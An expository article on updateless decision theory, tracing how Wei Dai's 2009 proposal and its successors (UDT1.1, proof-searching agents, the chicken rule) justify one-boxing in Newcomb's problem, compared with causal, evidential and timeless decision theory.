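# Updateless decision theory and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

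## Newcomb's problem and the answers on offer in 2009

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how an agent should act given its beliefs and desires. Wei Dai set it out in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. Roughly, a UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In the thought experiment known as Newcomb's problem, UDT advises taking one box and leaving a second, even though the second plainly contains money. Philosophers had by then argued over that advice for forty years, and Dai's proposal is easiest to understand alongside their existing answers.

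### The problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the choice, a reliable predictor, which LessWrong writers call Omega, studied the agent and predicted what it would do. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses.

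| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of the problem differ in how accurate the predictor is. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the agent first watches a thousand games, played by both one-boxers and two-boxers, and the predictor is right every time.

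The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. One of the principles came from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which most philosophers of the time knew. It values an act by averaging its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The other was dominance, which favours an act that does better whatever state the world is in. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between the two, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in a Cambridge University Press book. He had also tried the problem on friends and students. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his report that nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but "these people seem to divide almost evenly on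 the problem", with each half thinking the other silly.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the puzzle's conditions at length. The predictor works from evidence about the agent and can't see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, and cares only about the money from this one game. Without that last condition the puzzle is weaker, because an agent who expects to play again has an ordinary reason to build a reputation for one-boxing. Nozick added that an agent who decides by tossing a coin will find the opaque box empty. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated but seldom matters, since the usual arguments all favour one act or the other outright.

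### Causal decision theory takes both

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by its expected effects. Taking the second box gains the player $1,000. It doesn't cause the opaque box to be empty, because the predictor settled that earlier and an act can't affect the past. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend on the far side can see inside. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

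To put this as an expected utility, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, and count utility in dollars:

One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 for every value of p, because the same p appears on both lines. The philosopher David Lewis, one of CDT's architects, held that the theory requires using the same p, since the probabilities that the box is full or empty must not be conditional on the act. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

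The value of p does affect how much the agent expects to win. Yudkowsky considers a predictor who filled the box in 63 of the last 100 games. A CDT agent who therefore sets p at 0.63 expects $631,000 from taking both boxes, but gets $1,000. The same agent would press a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100, at five for one, that the opaque box is full. To avoid this, the agent has to foresee that it will take both boxes and lower p accordingly. Its forecast is then correct, but it still ranks taking both boxes above taking only the opaque one.

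If the agent can commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, CDT recommends doing so, because the commitment causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, however, CDT recommends two-boxing, and an agent that had committed to one-boxing would wish it could break the commitment.

### Evidential decision theory takes one

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the descendant of Jeffrey's view. It values an act by the payoffs to expect given that the agent performs it, so the probability of a full box may differ from one act to the other. Say the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. Let B be the big prize and s the small one. A one-boxer finds B with probability a and otherwise gets nothing. A two-boxer always collects s, and finds B as well only when the predictor has slipped up:

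One-boxing: aB

Two-boxing: (1 − a)B + s

One-boxing comes out ahead when aB > (1 − a)B + s, which rearranges to

a > 1/2 + s/(2B)

With the standard sums the threshold is 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

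Only the ratio of the prizes counts. If the big prize is just ten times the small one, the threshold rises to 0.55.

People's intuitions don't follow this table very closely. Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, insisted that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts that, and points out that many later writers are content with 90%. Near-certainty has no special role in EDT's arithmetic, so anyone who one-boxes at 0.99 because of that arithmetic but two-boxes at 0.6 needs another reason for the switch.

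In the formula, a must be the probability that the predictor has read this particular agent correctly, given everything the agent knows about itself. A good overall record doesn't guarantee that this probability is high. Neal takes an example from a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is, and her classmates have just jeered at someone who one-boxed. Before she decides, she can work out that Cassandra expects philosophy students to take both boxes, and that the opaque box is therefore empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so even EDT gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. The 0.5005 threshold therefore applies only when the agent knows nothing that reveals the prediction.

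Professional philosophers remain split. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one, with the rest giving some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favored two boxes more strongly. In a small group of 48 from the same survey, 73% were for two boxes and 21% for one, which is UDT's answer, by the count in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong.

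### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted to justify taking one box, and so getting the million, without relying on the evidential theorist's reasons. His timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal theorist's main tool, the causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, but changes what goes into it.

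Yudkowsky motivates the change with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer knows the full physical state of both machines but hasn't done the multiplication, and knows only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. The observer should give each answer a 50% chance of appearing on each screen, but it would be unreasonable to give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. An ordinary causal graph gives that 25% because it treats the two displays as independent once the machines' physical states are known and no hidden physical cause remains to link them. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. He explains that the node represents uncertainty about a logical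 fact, which behaves in the graph like uncertainty about a cause, and that he isn't claiming the result physically acts on the machines.

He then treats a decision in the same way, as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. Suppose Andy is a mind that runs on copyable hardware. At seven, the experimenters copy him and put the copy through the entire choice, including the recorded announcement that they have already filled the opaque box or left it empty. They then fill the box if the copy one-boxes and leave it empty if the copy two-boxes. At eight, the original Andy makes his choice. In the graph, one node represents the output of Andy's decision computation. An arrow runs from that node to the copy's choice, and another runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. A third arrow runs from the node to Andy's choice at eight.

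A TDT agent works out its expected utility by setting that upstream node and following the arrows down:

- If the output is "one box", the copy one-boxes, the experimenters put in the million, and Andy collects $1,000,000.
- If the output is "both boxes", the copy two-boxes, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy collects $1,000.

CDT sets a different node, Andy's act at eight. It cuts that act off from everything upstream and varies it alone, which is why the same p appears on both lines of its calculation. Yudkowsky objects that the agent then considers a world in which Andy takes one box and his copy takes two, although both run the same computation, which is like expecting the two calculators to disagree. He concedes that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds, since a deterministic computation has only one output and the agent must compare several. His defense is that the TDT agent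 doesn't yet know which of these worlds is real, whereas the mismatch in the CDT agent's world is visible from the start. That defense is open to question, and Yudkowsky himself traces nearly all the confusion about such problems to this point.

A real predictor may not run a perfect copy of the agent. For an imperfect predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. If that probability is a, TDT calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, aB for one-boxing and (1 − a)B + s for two-boxing, so it has the same threshold for one-boxing.

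EDT and TDT disagree when an act is only a symptom of whatever causes a bad outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are fifty, against 10% of those who don't, because one gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing. Gum actually protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of abstainers, and among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. A simple EDT agent gives up gum, because chewing would be evidence that it carries the gene. A TDT agent chews. In its causal graph, no arrow leads from the output of its computation to the gene, so setting the output doesn't change the chance of carrying the gene. In Newcomb's problem an arrow does lead from the output to the prediction, so the TDT agent one-boxes. Evidential theorists could reply with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an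 agent who notices its craving for gum already has the evidence about its genes and may as well chew. But Eells concluded that his improved evidential agent would also take both of Newcomb's boxes.

It seems to follow that under TDT, unlike EDT, the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether to one-box. A predictor that was 90% accurate from looking up people's birthplaces, without modeling how they reason, would seem more like the gene than like Andy's copy, so a TDT agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky's own condition for one-boxing is a significant probability that the predictor uses a computation whose output correlates with the agent's.

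### August 2009

The paper with these diagrams is dated 2010. In the summer of 2009, LessWrong readers knew that Yudkowsky had a theory called timeless decision theory (TDT) and were trying to guess its contents. Dai asked him why he hadn't mentioned earlier that it was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty over things that pure calculation would settle, since that could have saved people a lot of time. Yudkowsky replied the same month with a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, listing starting ideas from which he said a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory. The post summarizes TDT in one instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". It also gives a formula, in which the total for each action A is the sum of the utilities of every outcome, each weighted by the probability that the outcome would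 follow if "this computation yields A". The action to take is the one with the highest total.

Yudkowsky wrote that a proper account of TDT would need a mini-book, and he wasn't sure that writing it was the best use of his time. He estimated that the theory handled 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also listed gaps, including the lack of a general method for drawing TDT's graphs when one computation depends on another, or reasons about another without simulating it. He acknowledged that Dai and a fellow contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might already have solved one of the other open problems "with their updateless decision theory".

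## How Wei Dai's theory arrives at one-boxing, 2009 to 2010

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) opens by saying there is little hope of seeing Yudkowsky's TDT in print soon, so it sets out to build a coherent theory from ideas already circulating on LessWrong, plus a few of Dai's own. The resulting theory is a recipe for a computer program, and it leads to one-boxing once someone describes Newcomb's problem in the form the recipe needs.

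### The 2009 algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, which contains all its memories and everything its sensors have reported. It must return an output string, Y. Dai asks what would follow if S, on input X, returned Y rather than some other string Z. Running S to see what it returns doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

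One immediate consequence is that any program that calls S with input X gets Y back and continues from there. Other consequences take more reasoning to work out. A program might call a different routine, S′, that always gives the same output as S, perhaps because it is the same function written another way. Choosing the output of S then settles the output of S′. The match can also be partial, as when S′ agrees with S only on some inputs or returns only the first bit of S's output. Dai calls all of these logical consequences of the choice. An accurate prediction of the agent is another, since the predictor's output depends on what S would return.

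Dai connects computations to boxes and money by treating the physical universe as a program that contains S, called a world program. The agent may not know which program it is in, so it keeps a list of all the programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3, and so on. An execution history is a complete record of one program's run, and E is a list of histories, one per program. A utility function U assigns a number to every such list. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a prior over the programs and a utility for each program's history.

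In general S can't work out exactly what a complicated program would do if S returned Y. Dai assumes a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", that forms beliefs about this. For each candidate Y it supplies a probability distribution over the possible lists of histories, P_Y. The algorithm then computes, for every Y,

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over all E,

and returns the Y with the highest total.

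Dai acknowledged that the theory was missing a lot. Nobody knew how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts systematically, or how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was a "temporary placeholder".

S also never updates its beliefs on X, as an ordinary Bayesian agent would by ruling out some worlds and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. It uses X only to find where its answer matters. If a program never calls S with X and doesn't depend on the answer in any other way, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so S can ignore it.

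In ordinary situations, an agent that chooses this way still benefits from what it learns. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to give the proportion of red among the balls still in the urn: 1/2 at the start, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian would give the same answers. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out more generally in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that acting on updated beliefs is usually the best policy. An agent that chooses policies can therefore behave like an updating agent whenever that is best, but an updating agent can't always follow the policy that the first agent would choose.

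### Newcomb's problem as a world program

Dai's post never works through Newcomb's problem. The predictor puzzle it does work through is Counterfactual Mugging, which comes up below. But a world program for Newcomb's problem in the same notation is short:

```
def P():
    if Omega_Predict(S, "two boxes") == "one-box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    if S("two boxes") == "one-box":
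        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The input "two boxes" stands for everything the agent knows when it chooses, including Omega's explanation of the rules. Omega's routine examines S in the first line of the program, and the program calls S later, when the agent picks its boxes.

If the predictor is perfect, Omega_Predict returns whatever S returns. If S returns "one-box", the opaque box gets $1,000,000 and the agent collects $1,000,000. If S returns "two-box", the opaque box stays empty and the agent collects $1,000. S compares these amounts and returns "one-box".

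With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the mathematical intuition has to spread its probability over more than one history:

| Execution history | Payoff | Probability if S returns "one-box" | Probability if S returns "two-box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full, agent takes one | $1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Box empty, agent takes one | $0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Box full, agent takes both | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
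| Box empty, agent takes both | $1,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Expected payoff | | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT and TDT reach these same totals at the same accuracy. By keeping p fixed, CDT in effect holds the result of the first line fixed and varies only the later call to S.

One reader of the post wanted to treat the predictor as an opaque "oracle" that returns the agent's future output by stipulation, fearing that an agent that tried to simulate the world might otherwise end up simulating a simulation of itself forever. Dai thought this was unnecessary because S would notice that the world program calls it twice, "once inside the simulator and once 'for real'", and would compute that "one-box" is the better output. Dai also asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to model the meeting with a special oracle. A human who puts the oracle into the problem may already have done most of the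 AI's work. The reader countered that no algorithm can always recognize which parts of a program amount to predictions of the agent. Dai agreed, and thought an AI would have to rely on methods that sometimes give wrong answers. That seems reasonable, but nobody had specified the subroutine for recognizing these predictions, which is the step that matters most for one-boxing.

This derivation does not depend on the refusal to update. In the standard problem the agent sees the same closed box whether or not the money is inside, so it has nothing to update on. The million enters the calculation because the prediction depends on S. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish these two ideas within UDT: choosing a policy before taking observations into account, and evaluating a choice by what follows logically from the algorithm's output.

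MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the logical link from updatelessness more formally. They define a theory that keeps the logical link but updates on observations, and it one-boxes in the standard problem. The logical link is therefore sufficient for one-boxing, but it isn't necessary, because they also define an updateless version of CDT that one-boxes. Ordinary CDT evaluates changes to the act, while updateless CDT evaluates changes to the agent's decision rule, which influences both the act and the prediction in their causal graph. Both theories get the million by choosing something that the prediction depends on. They disagree in a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, where updateless CDT defects.

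### When the agent can see the million

Now make both boxes transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. With two possible observations and two possible acts, the agent has four policies to choose from. At 99% accuracy they come out as follows:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
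|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An agent using UDT follows the best policy, which is to leave the visible $1,000 when the million is there and take it when the million isn't.

CDT and EDT both two-box, so their expected payoff is $11,000. EDT no longer has a reason to one-box, because an agent that can already see the money learns nothing more about it from its own choice. The theory that updates but keeps the logical link also two-boxes here, as MacDermott and colleagues show, so in this version not updating does affect the choice.

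UDT's choice is hard to feel comfortable with. The agent can see $1,001,000, nobody will take any of it away, and it still leaves $1,000 behind. MacDermott and colleagues reply that agents who would take both boxes hardly ever see that much money. Given the chance beforehand, a CDT or EDT agent would bind itself to one-box on seeing the million. A UDT agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, so it gets the same result without needing that chance. This won't persuade someone who thinks a rational choice must be the best one available now, given everything the agent now knows. They can accept that agents with this policy end up with more money and still deny that it is rational to follow the policy once the money is in view.

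The wording of the predictor's rule matters too. In some versions, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box, regardless of what the agent sees. An agent could then adopt the policy of taking one box only if the million is missing. If the predictor fills the box, this agent takes both, and if the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes one, so the prediction is wrong either way and the problem contradicts itself. Some philosophers forbid such policies. The contradiction also disappears if the predictor instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because the agent's policy determines that whether or not the box is full.

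### Counterfactual Mugging

Nesov's Counterfactual Mugging goes further, because the agent pays after learning that it can't win. Omega tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

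Dai's program starts the agent with a balance of $100. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

- If S("heads") returns "give $100", the agent ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050.
- If S("heads") returns a refusal, the agent ends with $100 either way.

So a UDT agent pays, even if the predictor is quite poor. The choice to pay only has to raise the chance of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point, and it does if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

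An agent that updates on the coin gives the tails branch a probability of zero and keeps its $100. Seeing heads doesn't change the sum for a UDT agent, because both branches keep the weights they had before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a later LessWrong post, justifies this on the grounds that the decision logically affects both universes, which are assumed to have equal weight.

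AlephNeil, a LessWrong contributor, offered a more intuitive defense in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). If there is no difference in principle between a person and a machine that works in exactly the same way, then Omega's simulation of the agent is as much the agent as the one being asked for money. The puzzle is then equivalent to a much easier game, in which a coin falls and the player, who can't see it, may press a button that costs $100 on heads and wins $10,000 on tails. Almost anyone would press it. But a skeptic will deny the equivalence, because the agent in the original puzzle has seen the coin.

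Yudkowsky had been stuck on this problem. He wrote in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* that the problem fell outside the class TDT dealt with, and he congratulated Dai on possibly having solved it. Dai credited Nesov with the no-update idea. Gary Drescher, the author of *Good and Real*, pointed out that his book had argued for a similar conclusion in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent gives up the $1,000 even though the large box is empty.

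Yudkowsky also called the theory "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", and gave an example. Someone flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, they create an astronomical number of copies of you in green rooms and just one in a red room. You wake up and see red walls. Someone who reasons as if they were a randomly chosen copy would be almost certain that the coin landed tails. An agent following Dai's algorithm would act as if the odds were still even.

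### The Smoking Lesion

So far UDT has chosen whatever goes along with the better outcome, so it can look like EDT without the updating. The Smoking Lesion is the usual test of whether the two differ. It has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable. CDT smokes, and a simple EDT agent abstains. Yudkowsky and Soares, who present a close relative of UDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), observe that the agent we'd expect to do best across Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion takes one box and smokes.

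AlephNeil argued that UDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, although the two problems look almost identical when drawn as trees. In Newcomb's problem, Omega reads the agent's source code but doesn't alter it. The lesion is supposed to make people smoke without changing what they want, and AlephNeil thought this could only mean that it writes part of their source code before they have any control over it. UDT chooses as though all of the source code were still open. It therefore ignores the correlation between the lesion and the decision, treats the lesion as a chance event, and recommends smoking.

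The first commenter liked the post but thought that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The complaint is partly justified, because the correlation is part of the problem as stated and AlephNeil's solution depends on removing it.

There is a reason for removing it, however, because the lesion can be written into a world program in more than one way. If it changes the agent's code, the people with lesions aren't running S, and their behavior doesn't show what follows from S's output. If it gives them a craving instead, the craving is part of the input X, and the agent can take it into account before choosing, much as in Eells's tickle defense. The output of S doesn't affect who has the lesion in either case. MacDermott and colleagues mention that philosophers doubt whether the problem is well defined, and that UDT lacks a formal definition that would settle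 what it recommends. UDT's answer thus depends on how someone writes the world program, and Drescher raised a similar worry about the programs that make UDT one-box.

### Choosing a whole policy: UDT1.1

The 2009 version of Dai's algorithm, now called UDT1, picks the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that good outputs for each input would together make a good policy overall, but in February 2010 found a case where they don't.

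Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match.

A person could solve this by deciding that number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B, but UDT1 has no way to do so. On input 1, it evaluates the consequences of returning A, which depend on what that implies about the output on input 2. If returning A on input 1 implies returning A on input 2, then by symmetry the same goes for B, so the copies always match and get nothing. If A on input 1 instead implies B on input 2, and the other way round, then both options seem to be worth $10, so UDT1 is indifferent and may return A. The other copy, following the same reasoning, also returns A, and they again get nothing.

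The revised algorithm, UDT1.1, sets its input aside at first. It lists every possible map from inputs to outputs and evaluates each one as a whole:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for first place. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, say in favor of the third row. Each copy looks at its number only after the tie is broken. Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

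Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. He uses M for the mathematical intuition. In UDT1, the expected utility of output Y on input X is

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of the histories E if the algorithm returns Y on receiving X. In UDT1.1, a whole map f takes the place of the pair X and Y:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

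The algorithm finds the map f* with the highest total and, when an input X arrives, returns f*(X). The calculation doesn't depend on X, so the algorithm needs to do it only once. But the calculation can be enormous. With two possible outputs, two inputs allow four maps, and twenty inputs allow more than a million.

Reasoning about logical correlations had failed to coordinate the two numbered copies of one agent, even though they wanted the same thing, so Dai thought it was unlikely to produce fair outcomes between agents with different code and different goals. UDT1.1 fixes only the case where all the agents share the same code and preferences.

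The revision makes no difference in the standard Newcomb's problem. There is only one input, so choosing a map is the same as choosing an output, and both versions take one box. With transparent boxes, the revision can make a small difference. Suppose UDT1 sees an empty box and its mathematical intuition treats taking both boxes now as a sign that it would also take both on seeing a full one. UDT1 would then leave the $1,000 behind and end up with the second-best policy in the table of four, worth $990,000. UDT1.1 compares the four policies directly and chooses the best one, which is worth $10 more.

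## Proofs of the verdict and objections to it, since 2010

UDT takes one box because the world program ties the prediction to the agent's own algorithm. In February 2010 Drescher asked what justifies writing the program that way.

### Drescher's objection

The challenge came in the comments under Drescher's post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). Dai's program hands the predictor S, the same algorithm that later picks the boxes. Someone could instead hand it a constant, S1, standing for the code that the predictor examined:

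```
if Omega_Predict(S1, "two boxes") == "one-box":
```

The rest of the program stays the same. Even if S1 is the same code as S, it doesn't change when the agent considers what would happen if S returned something else. The contents of the opaque box therefore don't change either, and taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, as in CDT's calculation. Drescher thought Dai's version was correct and this one wrong, but he wanted a reason. Without one, he wrote, UDT "may covertly beg the question".

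He had reason to be suspicious, because his post had just shown how easily a definition of "depends on" can go wrong. In the post's example, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if exactly one of two statements is true: that the agent would take one box on seeing the million, or that a certain distant digit of pi is zero. The agent can't calculate the digit, so it gives zero a 10% chance. Once it sees the million, it can infer that the digit is zero if it takes both boxes and isn't zero if it takes one. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that a computation depends on the agent's decision if supposing a particular decision lets us infer something new about the computation's output. By that definition the digit of pi depends on the agent's choice, and a TDT agent that cared enough about the digit would take both boxes to make it zero.

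Dai showed that UDT avoids the mistake. Suppose the agent values the digit being zero at a billion dollars. One-boxing on seeing the million then has an expected value of $100,900,100, and two-boxing has an expected value of $100,101,000. The digit has a 10% chance of being zero in both calculations, because UDT does not update on seeing the million. Drescher found this elegant, then asked about the program behind it.

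One reader replied that the program is part of the problem's description, so if two programs fit the description and disagree, the problem is underspecified. In the version with S1, the reader argued, Omega is predicting somebody else. Drescher answered that the two programs agree about everything that actually happens. They differ only over what would have happened if S had returned something else, which a decision theory is meant to determine. He seems right, since anyone who writes the program so that both calls vary together has already settled the dispute with CDT.

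Dai's own reply helps more. S is the actual code of UDT, not a variable in the program, so it shouldn't matter whether a program contains S or S1. If they are the same code, S1's output is one of the logical consequences of the choice. But working out those consequences means supposing that S gives outputs it doesn't give, and nobody had specified which inferences the agent may draw from a mathematically false supposition. Dai's theory left that to the "mathematical intuition".

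### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed a definite rule in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (August 2010). The agent is a function, agent(), inside a larger program, world(), which returns a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A is an action and U is a payoff. It then returns the action with the highest U it found.

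Let 1 stand for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, two theorems are easy to prove:

- agent()==1 implies world()==1000000
- agent()==2 implies world()==1000

Both follow from the text of world() alone, whatever is inside agent(). The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

The agent never two-boxes, so "agent()==2" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. Even so, if the agent's proof system is consistent, the agent can't find a proof that two-boxing yields a billion dollars. If it found one, it would two-box to get the billion. "agent()==2" would then be true and the payoff would be $1,000, so the proof system would be inconsistent. The agent can't use this argument to rule out two-boxing in advance, because it would first have to prove that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents.

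Slepnev's rule answers part of Drescher's objection, since the agent doesn't rely on the names in the program. If world() calls a differently written routine that provably returns the same value as agent(), the agent can find that proof and count the routine as depending on its choice. The agent then one-boxes in the version with S1 too. But the rule doesn't help when the predictor merely resembles the agent and no proof connects them.

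The agent also needs statements that are provable, not just true. A commenter imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an agent that relies on a source of probabilities instead of proofs. The source assigns 99% probability to each of two statements, "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Dai's mathematical intuition could therefore assign high probability only to true statements and still lead the agent to the worse choice.

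### Spurious proofs and playing chicken

Slepnev's first agent is protected because it checks every proof up to the limit and takes the largest payoff. But the limit is an arbitrary number, and an agent without one has to stop somewhere else, for example at the first payoff it can prove for each action. That can go badly wrong even in a trivial problem. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that may take $5 or $10 and knows the order in which it will find proofs. The agent could reason as follows:

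1. Suppose my proof system proves that I take the $5.
2. Then it also proves that I don't take the $10.
3. A false statement implies anything, so it proves "if I take the $10, I get $0".
4. If I find that proof before the honest one, I compare $5 with $0 and take the $5.

The system has now proved that if it can prove the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. So the system proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take it. Every step is valid, and "if I take the $10, I get $0" is even true in the logician's sense, because the agent never takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, a proof that the agent two-boxes would likewise yield a proof that one-boxing pays nothing, and the agent would two-box and get only $1,000.

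Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) blocks this with a step devised by Nesov. The agent has an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that can tell it whether any given statement is provable in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
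2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the opening step "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that the agent doesn't one-box, the agent would one-box, making the proved statement false. A sound system, which proves only true statements, therefore can't rule out any of the agent's actions.

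Two lemmas then show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if the system is sound. First, the system proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, which again follows from the world program alone. Second, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields $42. One-boxing can't yield both amounts, so the system would have proved that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then immediately one-box, making the system unsound. A sound system therefore proves only the original two payoffs, and the agent takes one box because $1,000,000 is more than $1,000.

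The proof establishes a fairly narrow claim. It assumes a device that nobody can build and a world program simple enough for the agent to prove how much utility each action yields. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, playing chicken or something equivalent is the only strategy guaranteed to find the best action. But he finds it unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep playing chicken. The method is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, which have trouble conditioning on an action they are certain not to take.

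Spurious proofs can also arise by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev constructs a valid proof that leads an agent to take 5 when it could have had 10. If the world program runs a long calculation before returning the 10, the non-spurious proof gets longer but the spurious one doesn't. A designer could then reasonably tell the agent to try actions with short proofs first and end up with one that takes the 5.

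### Agent Simulates Predictor

Newcomb's predictor usually knows more than the agent. In April 2010 Drescher proposed a version, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

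The agent runs the simulation and learns the forecast. It is now certain of the forecast whichever action it considers, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The simulation correctly shows this, and the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If it had been unable to run the simulation, it might have won the million.

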